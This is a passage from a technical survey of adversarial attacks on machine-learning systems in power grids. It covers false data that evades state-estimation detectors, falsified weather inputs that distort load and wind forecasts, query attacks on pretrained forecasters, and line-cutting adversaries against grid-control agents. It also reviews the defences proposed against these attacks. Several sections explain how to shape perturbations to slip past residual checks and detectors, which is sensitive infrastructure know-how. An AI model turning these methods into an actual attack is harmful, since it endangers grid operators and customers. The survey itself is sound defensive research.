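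Adding physics to a detector's inputs can also help. Islam and colleagues tested a neural network structured around the grid's connections, with and without extra inputs that measure how well the readings satisfy the power-flow equations. The borrowed attack evaded the network 90% of the time without the extra inputs and 12% of the time with them. The improvement applies only to attacks designed without accounting for the physics.

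### Evading the detector without losing the attack

An attacker who knows *H* can pass the residual test by restricting the perturbation to the form δ = *Hd* and searching over *d*. The total false data is then *H*(*c* + *d*), which leaves the residual unchanged, just as *Hc* does. On the 14-bus grid, this reduces the search from 54 numbers to at most 13. The attacker that Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor simulated could alter at most half of the states, which reduces the search further.

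The smaller search space doesn't protect the detector. On the 118-bus grid, Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and control of 75 to 90 meters. After the attacker applied perturbations of the permitted form, the detector caught between 0.9% and 18.9% of the attacks.

But the perturbation may also undo the attack's intended effect. The easiest way to evade a detector is to shrink the false data until it has little effect, and Li and colleagues used this as their baseline. Their gradient-based attack did better, but in the successful cases the average size of the perturbation was between about half and nearly all of the average size of the total false data, so the attacker had to change much of the original attack to evade the detector.

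How much the size of a perturbation matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to shift the electricity price at one location needs a specific false state, which a large perturbation would spoil, but one who only wants to give the control centre a badly wrong picture of the grid can use any false state far enough from the truth. Defences that assume small perturbations, as many from image research do, offer little protection against an attacker with this broader aim.

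Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure called the change of attack intensity, the size of the false data after the perturbation divided by its size before:

‖*a* + δ‖₂ / ‖*a*‖₂, where *a* = *Hc*.

A value near one is supposed to mean that the perturbation has preserved the attack. They report that attacks with higher success rates generally have lower values. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor found that, with their version of the Carlini–Wagner method, the measure also fell as the false data to be hidden grew larger, and their defence caught more of the attacks.

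However, this ratio compares only sizes. It could still be one if the original false data made a line appear overloaded and the perturbed data made it appear lightly loaded by the same amount, even though the attack would now have the opposite effect. A better test would run both sets of readings through the estimator and compare the quantities an operator acts on, such as the estimated flow on the target line.

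### Fixed defences against an attacker who knows them

Zografopoulos and colleagues argue that "static" defences, which leave the model unchanged once it is in service, mainly protect against attacks the developer has seen before. An adaptive attacker can study the defended model and design a new attack against it. The researchers consider this especially serious in power grids, because continuous monitoring gives an intruder plenty of time to learn.

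Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor tested four static defences on grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses: two forms of adversarial training, a method that hides the gradient, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes. None of the four caught any adversarial attacks on any grid when the attacker always knew the latest parameters.

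Li and colleagues report less bleak results. Their attacker also knew the defended model, but adversarial training raised the share of attacks caught from 0.9–18.9% to 5.9–69.3%. It worked worst when the attacker controlled 75 meters and best when the attacker controlled 90. Distillation was erratic, catching about 1% to 58% of attacks.

Part of the difference may come from how hard each attacker tried. Li and colleagues stopped their search after a set number of steps because an attack must finish before the next readings arrive, which happens every two to four seconds in a traditional SCADA system. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor let the search tune the balance between evading the detector and keeping the perturbation small. A defence that slows the attacker down might therefore have some value in practice, even if an attacker with enough time can always beat it in a simulation.

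Adversarial training was also slow. Li and colleagues needed about 650 seconds to train the network, compared with 10 seconds for ordinary training, because each adversarial input had to satisfy the circuit constraint. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%.

Li and colleagues also tried training a separate network to recognise adversarial inputs, but the training never converged. Such networks can work on images because adversarial images differ statistically from natural ones. Here, the physics that restricts the attacker also removes that clue, because perturbed false data obeys the same equations as ordinary false data. The two looked almost identical in the team's plots.

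Li and colleagues proposed making the input unpredictable. The operator adds a fixed number of zeros to the 186 readings, splitting them at random between the beginning and the end, and trains the detector to handle every arrangement. An attacker who knows the whole method still can't predict which arrangement the next set of readings will get. With two extra zeros there are three arrangements, so a perturbation that works for only one should fail two times out of three. In the simulations, detection improved sharply with the first one or two zeros and then more slowly. The results didn't match this calculation exactly because some perturbations worked for several arrangements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design perturbations to do this, though probably with less effect on the estimated state.

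### Moving target defence

Moving target defence changes the detector, or the grid itself, before an attacker can use what they have learned. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor combined both changes.

The defense uses a pool of ten variants of one base detector, which was trained on 5,000 normal and 5,000 falsified sets of readings. Each variant starts with the base detector's parameters, randomly altered by up to 10%, and is retrained on attacks of a different size. Some variants also receive adversarial training. The ten models decide by majority vote, and the operator replaces the whole pool at regular intervals. A perturbation designed for the base detector has to fool enough of the variants to change the majority decision, and most perturbations don't transfer that well. On the 14-bus grid, a pool with six adversarially trained members caught 94.2% of adversarial attacks.

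The other change is physical. Electronic devices on some transmission lines can adjust the lines' reactance, and every adjustment changes *H*. An attacker who still uses the old *H* produces false data that no longer fits the grid.

The effect can be small. In the three-meter example, suppose an adjustment makes the third meter read 1.2 times the unknown quantity, while the attacker still adds 0.1 to all three readings. The residual component is now 0.015 instead of zero, about the size of the noise. To make the attack stand out, the operator has to change the lines a good deal, which moves power flows away from their cheapest pattern. On the 14-bus grid, with adjustable devices on seven lines, the residual alarm alone caught only 9% of adversarial attacks when the changes to the lines were small.

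Using both methods together reduced the cost considerably:

| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Attacks caught | Preparation time | Rise in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, six adversarially trained | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | None |
| Large line changes, residual alarm only | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Large line changes, one retrained detector | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Small line changes, ten models, one adversarially trained | Over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

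For a grid that spends $1 million an hour on generation, the last option would cost $1,000 an hour and large line changes $16,000. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor assume that the operator already has the devices that adjust the lines. These amounts therefore exclude the price and upkeep of those devices, and a utility without them would pay much more.

A pool takes longer to prepare for a larger grid. The operator can prepare the next pool while the current one is running, and Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor cite earlier work suggesting that changes every few hours are frequent enough. But by their timings, a pool with six adversarially trained members would take almost three hours to build for the 118-bus grid under the nonlinear model. More computing power would make that manageable, but real transmission networks can have thousands of buses, and each new pool would also need testing before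 use. Once built, the pool takes only about a ten-thousandth of a second per decision.

The detection rates need more caution than the costs because the attackers in the two sets of tests had very different knowledge. In the tests of static defences, the attacker knew the latest version of the defended model. In the tests of the pool, the attacker knew only the base model, and when the lines changed as well, the attacker's *H* was out of date. The zeros and the 99% therefore don't show that a pool is inherently harder to fool than a single model. An attacker who obtained all ten current models could search for a perturbation that fools enough of them to win the vote, and one who learned the new *H* could again produce false data that leaves the residual unchanged.

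The claim that static defences fail against adaptive attackers is therefore right in that nobody should rely on one fixed model whose parameters may leak. The evidence for changing defences shows only that secrets which expire quickly are useful. How useful they are depends on whether the attacker can learn faster than the operator can make changes, and these experiments relied on an assumption about this. The task force report is not an independent endorsement, because Chen and Lakshminarayana co-wrote it.

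### Harder test cases for detectors

A high detection rate is little evidence of robustness if the detector has been tested only on crude attacks. Islam and colleagues built a neural network that generates false data for more demanding tests. It learns from past readings how measurements normally move together, then produces altered readings that roughly keep those relationships. It doesn't need the grid's wiring plan or any knowledge of the detectors.

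The test used a year of hourly demand from PJM, spread over the 300-bus grid with synthetic local profiles. The simulated operator had sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of them. Islam and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 5% of normal hours.

On average, the ten learned detectors missed 84% of the generator's test cases and wrongly flagged 5% of normal hours, although their training data had included examples of all eight kinds of attack. Even the strongest detector, which used the power-flow equations, missed 74% of these cases, and the residual tests missed more than 83%.

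To measure the effect on the operator's picture of the grid, Islam and colleagues added up the sizes of the errors in estimated demand at every bus. The total averaged 22% of actual demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the estimate of total demand was off by only about 15 megawatts in either direction. The errors would barely show up in a check on total demand, but an operator could still misjudge which lines were close to their limits. The study didn't simulate the dispatch that follows, so it is unknown whether this would lead to bad decisions.

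Islam and colleagues calculated a trade-off score by multiplying the average demand error by the evasion rate. Their generator scored 18.69% and the next-best attack 5.61%. The score isn't the probability of a successful attack, and it can be high for attacks that would not work. When the attacker controlled every sensor, the top two scores were closer, at 23.93% for their generator and 22.40% for the runner-up, which was a different generator. The learned detectors caught almost nine in ten of the runner-up's attacks. It scored well only because its demand errors were so large that an operator would probably have noticed them without any detector.

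The separate evasion rates are more informative than the score. They suggest that a detector can do well against random tampering and attacks borrowed from work on images, yet still miss false data that approximately obeys the grid's physics. They also weaken the argument that an attacker needs precise knowledge of *H*, an assumption that physical moving target defence partly relies on. But Islam and colleagues kept the grid fixed, so their results don't show whether a generator trained on past readings would still work if the operator changed the lines every few hours.

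### When the state estimator is itself a trained model

So far the estimator has been a formula, so only the detector could have the weaknesses of a trained model. This is starting to change in local distribution networks. Afrin (2023) explains in *On Adversarial Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques* that these networks have few real-time meters beyond the substation, often fewer readings than unknowns, and that many operators lack an accurate model of their lines. Under these conditions, least squares works badly or not at all, so researchers have proposed neural networks that are trained on past or simulated data to estimate the state directly.

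A neural network estimator gives an attacker a new target. With least squares, *H* and the weights determine how far a change in the readings moves the estimate. A neural network has no such guarantee, so a small change in the right direction could move its estimate much further than the physics would justify.

Afrin tested this on a simulated 33-bus network with smaller low-voltage networks attached, using consumption data from New York apartments. The estimator took 210 inputs and produced 162 voltages and angles. Only 18 of the inputs came from fast voltage sensors at six buses, and the other 192 were totals from smart meters.

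The attacks targeted two published estimators: a group of neural networks, and a method that looks up similar past readings. The attacker didn't know either estimator, so it computed perturbations on surrogate models. One attack used the fast gradient sign method. Another left the steadiest readings unchanged, since altering them is most likely to trigger the alarm. Afrin reports that the second attack went largely undetected and that the errors carried over into voltage control, where they caused extra wear on equipment and occasional voltages outside the safe range. Only an attacker who knew the target model could push the estimates in a chosen direction.

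The physical check is weaker here partly because the 210 inputs exceed the 162 unknowns by only 48, which leaves little redundancy for checking. If the least-squares rule applied, a random perturbation would leave about 23% of its squared size in the residual, compared with 76% on the 14-bus transmission grid.

Afrin's version of the alarm was also unusually lenient. Bad data detection normally compares a residual with the meter's measurement error. Afrin compared it with how much the reading varied over a day, which for household demand is far more than a working meter's error. A stricter alarm might have caught many of the attacks. But smart-meter totals are only rough substitutes for real-time measurements, and an operator who set a strict threshold for them could expect frequent false alarms. More sensors would help with both problems, because each independent reading is one more value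 the attacker has to match.

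## How altered inputs distort forecasts

State estimation checks meter readings against the laws of circuits, but load forecasts also use data that those laws don't constrain, such as weather forecasts. A temperature forecast for Zurich can be two degrees too low without contradicting any meter on the grid. Operators mostly get weather data from outside services, so an attacker might be able to alter it without entering the control centre's network.

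Forecasts always contain some error, so researchers measure an attack by how much it increases that error. They don't use robust accuracy, which is the share of labels a classifier still gets right under attack. The direction of the error also matters. A demand forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too high wastes money, while one that is too low by the same amount can leave too few generators running.

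Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, distinguish three aims. An untargeted attack makes the error as large as possible, but the result may look so strange that someone notices. A semi-targeted attack keeps the forecast within limits the attacker chooses, for example between 25% and 50% of capacity. A targeted attack pulls the forecast towards a curve *y*′ that the attacker has drawn in advance:

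minimise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*′) over all δ whose size is at most ε.

An untargeted attacker can't measure a forecast's error directly, because the true value isn't known yet. Attackers therefore usually substitute the model's forecast from unaltered data for the true value and look for a perturbation that moves the output away from it.

### A simulated office building

In the 2018 study that tested a power-quality classifier, Chen and colleagues also attacked a forecast of a building's electricity use. They simulated a 12-storey office building in Seattle for a year, in ten-minute steps, and trained a recurrent neural network (a network that processes a sequence one step at a time) to predict the building's consumption from the previous two hours of data. The attacker trained a surrogate model and altered 10% of the input values, including temperature setpoints and the number of people in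 the building.

On unaltered data from one test week, the forecast was off by 5.29% on average. The smallest perturbation changed temperatures by an average of 0.35% and occupancy by an average of 2.44%, and raised the error to 25.90%. Changing temperatures by 1.07% and occupancy by 6.94% raised the error to 31.55%, and changes of 1.86% and 12.36% raised it to 55.37%.

The temperature figures alone make the model look more fragile than it was, since occupancy changed about seven times as much in percentage terms. A percentage change in temperature also depends on the scale. For a room at 21°C (70°F), 1.86% is 0.4°C when calculated in Celsius but 1.3°F when calculated in Fahrenheit, which is nearly twice as large a change. The test showed that forecasts have the same weakness as classifiers, but it measured only the forecast error and didn't examine what a building manager would do with the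 wrong number.

### Falsified temperatures and Swiss demand

The follow-up study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019), covered all of Switzerland rather than one building. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on hourly national demand and on weather forecasts for the main cities, and let the attacker change only the temperatures.

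One study simulated two attackers, neither of whom knew the forecasting model's parameters. The first had historical data and trained a surrogate model. The second could submit inputs to the real model and see its forecasts, as a customer of a commercial forecasting service might. This attacker records the forecast after raising one temperature slightly, and again after lowering it slightly. Dividing the difference between the two forecasts by the difference between the two temperatures gives an estimate of how much the forecast changes per degree. After repeating this for every temperature, the attacker shifts each one slightly in the direction that makes the forecast more harmful, then starts again. With 24 hourly temperatures from each of five cities, every step would take 240 queries.

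On clean data, the three networks had average errors of 1.5% to 1.7%. When the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C), the errors rose to 9.0% to 12.7% with the surrogate and 11.7% to 13.1% with queries. Even changes of up to 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, on a system whose demand is normally 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts.

The surrogate results are probably somewhat too high, because the attacker trained on exactly the same data as the operator. The query results don't depend on shared training data, but obtaining them requires access to the model.

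### From forecast error to load shedding

Chen, Tan and Zhang then tested how the wrong forecasts affected a simulated power system. Large generators can take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones will run, a step called unit commitment. On the day, economic dispatch divides the actual demand among the generators that are running. A false forecast affects unit commitment, and the consequences appear during dispatch.

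The simulated system had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and no limits on how much power its lines could carry. It kept spare capacity on running generators, called spinning reserve, equal to 3% of forecast demand. If the scheduled generators could not meet actual demand, the simulation disconnected some customers, which is called load shedding.

Forecasts that were too high mainly raised costs. Small perturbations added little beyond the cost of starting extra generators, but larger ones sometimes led to an entirely different schedule. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that was the extra cost for the whole day, the attack raised the day's operating cost by roughly a fifth.

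Forecasts that were too low did more serious damage. In a ten-week test with temperature inputs altered by up to 4°F, the system shed load on 27% of days under the surrogate attack and on 31% under the query attack. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off. Around midday, demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, and the running generators could not meet it.

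A reserve absorbs ordinary errors easily. Suppose demand will be 8,000 megawatts and the forecast is 1.5% too low, at 7,880. The 3% reserve adds 236 megawatts, so the scheduled capacity is at least 8,116 and there is no shortage. If an attack makes the forecast 12% too low, it predicts only 7,040 megawatts. The reserve shrinks to 211 because it is a percentage of the false forecast, and the operator may be short by as much as 749 megawatts. (The real shortage may be smaller, because generators come in large units and the schedule often includes more capacity than it strictly needs.)

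A second paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added transmission lines and a comparison with clean forecasts. It gave each bus its own forecast and let the attacker choose which ones to falsify. With clean forecasts, the simulation never shed load. On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the network and could change temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. This attacker targeted demand forecasts near lines and generators that were already close to their limits. For the 118-bus grid, the paper illustrates a single day, when a few false forecasts left several generators off, overloaded lines and caused some load shedding.

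These numbers overstate the danger to a real grid, because the simulated operator had no way to recover. In both papers, the grid had enough generating capacity to meet demand, but some of it was switched off. A real operator could start fast generators, buy control energy as Swissgrid does, import power or pay large customers to use less. Operators also update their forecasts during the day, so a mistake from the day before can be corrected before the peak. A large enough error could exhaust these remedies, but operators could probably avoid much of the simulated load shedding by spending more money.

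Human review should catch some of the errors before they reach the schedule. An experienced forecaster would probably question a 12% drop in demand on an ordinary weekday, or notice that a second weather service disagreed by 4°F. A bias of 2% or 3% in one direction is much harder to spot, because forecasts are often that far off without an attack, but a reserve is also more likely to cover it. The most troublesome attack is therefore one that exceeds the reserve but still looks plausible. Neither paper simulated a reviewer, so neither measures how many such errors a person would catch.

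Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, reduces the effect of an error in only one of them. It offers less protection when all the models use the same falsified temperatures, because they may all be wrong in the same direction.

### Steering a wind power forecast

Operators schedule generators to cover demand minus expected wind and solar output, so overestimating the wind has much the same effect as underestimating demand. Heinrich and colleagues tested two kinds of wind power forecast, both with an eight-hour horizon. One predicted the output of individual wind farms in Australia from past output and a short series of wind speeds. The other predicted Germany's total wind output from weather maps, each divided into a grid of 100 by 85 cells.

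The attacker knew both models' parameters and could alter only the wind speeds, each by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The errors below are percentages of installed capacity.

| Forecast and training | No attack | Random noise | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single farms, ordinary | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Single farms, adversarial | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
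| Germany, adversarial | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |

According to the power curve of a common turbine, a 0.5 metre per second change in wind speed should never alter output by more than 10% of the turbine's capacity. The ordinary Germany model's error grew by 41 percentage points, so the model was reacting to patterns in the maps that had little to do with how much power the wind could produce.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect the size of the input explains the difference. The Germany model used five hourly maps, or 42,500 wind speeds, for each hour it predicted, while the farm model used one wind speed for each hour. As in the linear classifier with 200 voltage samples, many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

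Heinrich and colleagues could also steer the Germany forecast almost at will, making it rise, fall, stay constant or follow a zigzag. No real attacker would want a zigzag, but it tested how far the control extended. In an example for a single wind farm, the forecast matched the attacker's curve only when the limit was 20 times larger, at about 10 metres per second. By then the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast, with low wind where the attacker wanted low power.

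To compare such results, Heinrich and colleagues devised a score that combines two quantities. The first is

exp(1 − error under attack / error without attack),

with a maximum of 1. It equals 1 if the attack does no harm and 0.37 if the error doubles. The second uses the same kind of formula to measure how far the forecast moved towards the attacker's target. The total is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. The farm model scored at least 0.78 against every targeted and semi-targeted attack. The ordinary Germany model scored 0.10 or less, and adversarial training raised this to at least 0.46.

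Adversarial training looks more worthwhile here than it did for power-quality classifiers, but it raised the Germany model's error on clean data by about one percentage point of capacity. Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind power in 2021, so that is roughly 600 megawatts of extra error, and the operator would need reserves for it even if no attack ever came. The attack it defends against required an intruder who knew the model exactly and could edit every cell of the weather maps.

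An attacker might bias a wind forecast to make money rather than to cause a shortage, since expected wind output affects electricity prices. An attacker might target a model that forecasts prices directly for the same reason. The wrong price forecast would lead a trader to make a bad bid, and the trader would bear the loss unless the bid also changed which generators ran.

### Attacking pretrained forecasters by query

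A pretrained time-series model is trained on a large collection of unrelated series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Some of these models are adapted from language models, while others are trained only on numerical series. A utility may use one through an online service whose vendor keeps the parameters secret but lets customers submit inputs. Query-based attacks are therefore more relevant here than for a model on an internal platform.

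*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on several such models that takes very few queries. The attacker obtains a normal forecast, then adds a small random signal to the input and checks whether the new forecast is closer to a target made of random noise. The attacker uses this comparison to estimate a direction and shifts every reading by 2% of the dataset's mean.

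On two sets of hourly data from electricity transformers, the attack raised the average error of the language-model-based forecasters and TimeGPT, a commercial pretrained model, by 3% to 23%. Random noise of the same size had effects ranging from an 8% decrease in error to a 15% increase. The attack usually raised error more than noise did, but on this data the effect was far smaller than the paper's warnings about severe degradation suggest. TimeGPT's error rose by only 3% on one dataset and 5% on the other, about as much as the error of two conventional neural networks trained on the same data.

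The method may explain the modest results. As written, the formula divides a single change in the loss by each entry of the random signal. The attack then keeps only the signs, so the readings either all move with the original random signal or all move against it. This choice between two random directions is much less informative than measuring the slope for each reading separately.

A more persistent search for harmful input changes increases forecast error more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, used a method that tries many directions in turn. It adds a small step to the input, keeps the step if the forecast gets worse, and otherwise tries the reverse. They compared it with projected gradient descent on the four models for which they report gradient results. The table gives the average increase in error relative to clean data,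 over a range of budgets.

| Model | Electricity, gradient | Electricity, queries | Solar, gradient | Solar, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 2,725% | 145% | 4,879% | 303% |
| TimeMoE | 19% | 37% | 65% | 143% |
| UniTS | 18% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Moirai | 31% | 6% | 105% | 72% |
| Chronos | – | 5% | – | 63% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 53% | – | 164% |

Pretrained forecasters differ too much to be called vulnerable or robust as a group. The TimesFM result applies to a version with 200 million parameters, and a larger version was less vulnerable. The TimeMoE results show why a test needs more than one attack. Query-based attacks damaged its forecasts more than gradient-based attacks did, probably because the model's internal structure disrupts the gradient without making the forecast more stable.

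These budgets are hard to convert into megawatts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set the largest change to each reading as a multiple of the input's variance, which is in squared units. If the series has a standard deviation of 1, their upper limit allows every reading to be off by a full standard deviation, which few operators would consider subtle.

The most recent readings had the most influence on the forecast. A longer history made the models more accurate on clean data but also gave the attacker more to alter. In one test, extending the input from 128 to 512 values increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. Biasing the whole forecast, by scaling it or making it drift, was easier than changing a few chosen hours, for example to hide an evening peak.

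An attacker can distort forecasts without altering data continuously. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by someone who sees readings as they arrive and can store only a limited number. The attack acts when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It multiplied the forecast error by up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps, so occasional data checks could easily miss it.

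### Detecting and repairing the input

Retraining a large pretrained model on adversarial inputs is expensive, and a utility that rents the model cannot do it, so researchers have proposed checking the data before the forecast. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that compares forecasts from several shortened versions of the same input, which is possible because these models accept inputs of any length. An attacker tunes the perturbation to the full sequence, so forecasts from shortened versions of an attacked input tend to disagree. The paper reports strong detection on three energy datasets under black-box and white-box attacks.

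A control centre that rejects suspicious data still needs a forecast. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) therefore combines a detector with a method for repairing inputs. The detector splits the past 256 hours into an earlier and a later part, forecasts the later part from the earlier one, and compares the result with the readings received for that period. Six small models use different evidence, including this comparison, the time of day and the shape of the forecast. A seventh combines their outputs and accepts or rejects the input.

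To repair a rejected input, the system separates the slow trend from the finer detail and finds a similar stretch in the same customer's or region's clean history. It reduces the detail until the input resembles that stretch more closely. If the history contains nothing similar enough, the system instead uses a simple forecast that assumes recent conditions will continue.

The tests used hourly data from PJM regions, Romania and 40 individual customers. The altered inputs came from either the query attack by Liu and colleagues or GenIAS, a generator of realistic anomalies. The best version of the detector had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, and where 1 is perfect) above 0.91 in all six combinations of dataset and alteration method. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. Half the test inputs were adversarial, so a detector that rejected every input would have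 scored 0.67.

Real attacks would be much rarer, so false alarms matter more. The best method tested for combining the six verdicts wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean inputs. With hourly checks, that would be about one false alarm every two days for each series, and a utility monitoring hundreds of series would have hundreds of false alarms a day.

Repairing the altered inputs reduced their error by 35% to 83%. Shi and colleagues measure this error as the squared difference from the clean data, divided by the clean data's variation, so a flat line at the correct average would score 1. The 83% reduction took the PJM data from 11.5 to 1.9, which is still worse than the flat line. The alterations were evidently large, so detecting them is little evidence that the method would detect a bias of a few per cent. Repair removed 39% to 89% of the forecast error that the attack had added in one model,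 but only 9% to 45% in another.

In a separate test, repair worked least well during rare events, when demand is hardest to predict and reserves are most likely to be short. It removed 62% of the input error in normal conditions, 43% after a seasonal shift and 29% during rare events. The system attempted to repair only 55% of rejected inputs during rare events.

Speed is less of a concern. On a powerful workstation, detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, against a limit of 16 milliseconds drawn from a standard for substation messages. The worst case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send the message, but a demand forecast that changes once an hour doesn't need to meet that limit.

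The important missing test is an attacker who optimises against the detector. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. Yet neither of the two attacks they used tries to avoid detection. An adaptive attack would search for a perturbation that makes

*L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) − λ · *D*(*x* + δ)

as large as possible, where *D* is the detector's confidence that the input is adversarial and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it. The attacker could estimate *D* with a surrogate model or by watching which inputs the system rejects. Fixed detectors of false meter data did badly against attackers of this kind, and nothing in the forecasting results suggests that these detectors would do better. Forecast inputs may even be easier to disguise, because the attacker doesn't have to satisfy the equations of the grid.

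## How altered observations lead control models to wrong actions

A control model turns readings directly into actions, such as changing a transformer's setting, discharging a battery or rerouting power through a substation. A load forecast, by contrast, passes through a scheduling calculation, and often a person, before any generator starts or stops. The control model acts every few minutes or every hour, and each action changes the grid and therefore the next readings.

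Most of the control models in this research are reinforcement-learning agents. During training, an agent receives a reward after each action, and that reward might include a penalty for every voltage outside its limits. From these rewards, the agent learns a policy, a rule for picking the action with the highest expected total reward.

### How one wrong action affects later steps

At each step *t*, the grid has a true state *s*ₜ and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ. The policy π picks an action, *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ), and the grid moves to a new state:

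*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ).

Here *F* represents the physics of the grid, and *w*ₜ represents outside influences such as demand and sunshine. An attacker who falsifies the readings changes the observation to *s*ₜ + δₜ, but *F* still applies to the true state, so the false data affects the grid only through the agent's actions.

Suppose an agent controls a voltage regulator, a transformer whose output it can raise or lower in steps of 0.625% of the nominal voltage. The true voltage is exactly nominal, but an attacker makes it read 5% low. The agent raises the output by eight steps, which leaves the true voltage 5% high, at the edge of the usual limits. If the attacker keeps subtracting 5%, the next reading is exactly nominal and the agent has no reason to reverse the increase. The agent can correct the high voltage once the attack stops and the next reading shows it.

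A wrong battery action is harder to undo. An agent that discharges a battery at noon because of a false reading has less energy for the evening peak, even if the attack ended hours earlier and the agent has responded sensibly to accurate readings since then.

The attacker therefore wants a whole sequence of perturbations that will

minimise *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T, with every δₜ inside the budget,

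where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. This is a hard search, because each perturbation changes all the states that follow. One shortcut is to attack each step separately, pushing the agent towards whichever action looks worst at that moment. Another is to train a second agent whose reward is the negative of the first one's. The second agent can learn to wait until a mistake would be expensive.

### Cutting lines is a different test

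In many tests of "adversarial" grid control, the adversary changes the grid itself, usually by disconnecting a line, and the agent receives an accurate observation of the damaged grid. An agent that fails such a test can't cope with outages, whereas one that fails when someone falsifies its readings depends too heavily on data that may be wrong. An agent could easily pass one kind of test and fail the other.

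Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran an early line-cutting test in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. They attacked agents that had won Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which agents keep a simulated grid running by switching connections at substations and adjusting generators. Each step represents five minutes, and a test lasts 864 steps, or three days, unless a blackout ends it sooner.

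The adversary could disconnect a line once every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from roughly a sixth of the lines, excluding those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Pan and colleagues trained the adversary by reinforcement learning against each winning agent, whose policy stayed fixed. They also tested two simpler adversaries, one that cut lines at random and one that favoured heavily loaded lines.

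The table gives the average reward, with the number of steps before a blackout in brackets. KAIST and PARL are the two winning agents. The larger grid has 36 substations and 59 lines and is part of the 118-bus test grid.

| Adversary | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, larger grid | PARL, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 (813) | 41.2 (738) | 772,900 (864) |
| Random cuts | 19.0 (343) | −67.6 (55) | 94,700 (104) |
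| Cuts favouring loaded lines | 18.9 (322) | −69.7 (44) | 139,900 (155) |
| Learned | −15.4 (160) | −80.8 (35) | 6,000 (7) |

Pan and colleagues report that their attack lowered performance by over 90%. PARL's reward fell by 99%, but a percentage change in KAIST's reward means little because its scale runs from −100 to 100, and zero is the score of an agent that does nothing on an undisturbed grid. The number of steps survived, which is easier to compare, fell by 80% on the small grid and by 95% and 99% on the larger one.

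Random line cuts, which take no skill, caused much of this damage. They alone lowered the KAIST agent's reward on the small grid from 73.8 to 19.0 and ended the average test on the larger grid in under five hours. Operators normally plan for the loss of any single line because storms and equipment failures also cause such losses. An agent that can't handle random cuts therefore has a reliability problem even without attackers.

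The learned adversary's advantage over random line cuts was largest against PARL, which survived 104 steps under random cuts but only 7 under the adversary's. The adversary was also effective against agents it had not trained against. After training against KAIST, it cut the survival of NANYANG, the third-placed agent in the same competition, from 451 steps to 98. An adversary trained against NANYANG itself reduced it only to 186. Perturbations of grid measurements often transfer poorly between models, but losing a line that carries a lot of power affects any controller.

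The same comparison shows the risk of choosing an agent by its score on an undisturbed grid. KAIST scored 47.9 there and NANYANG 2.7. Against the adversary trained on KAIST, however, KAIST did worse than NANYANG, scoring −81.7 to NANYANG's −64.9.

Pan and colleagues then used the adversary for adversarial training, in which KAIST trained normally for 100 rounds and then for another 100 with the adversary cutting lines. Under attack by the learned adversary, survival rose from 46 steps to 333 and the reward from −76.5 to −39.0. Performance on an undisturbed grid also improved, from 41.2 to 56.3, and the retrained agent completed all ten test scenarios without a blackout. Training with random cuts gave no protection against the learned adversary, and the agent survived an average of only 24 steps.

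With the retrained agent in control, the grid still blacked out after about 28 hours of a three-day test, and even this result may overstate the agent's robustness. The adversary stayed fixed during training, but an attacker would train a new one against the retrained agent. Pan and colleagues did not train the agent and adversary in turn, which they left for future work.

Standard benchmarks now include adversaries that cut power lines. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (2026) uses a 118-bus benchmark with an "adversarial opponent" that represents malicious or extreme outside events. A good score on this benchmark is evidence that an agent can handle disturbances, but not that it can handle false readings.

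### Falsified voltages

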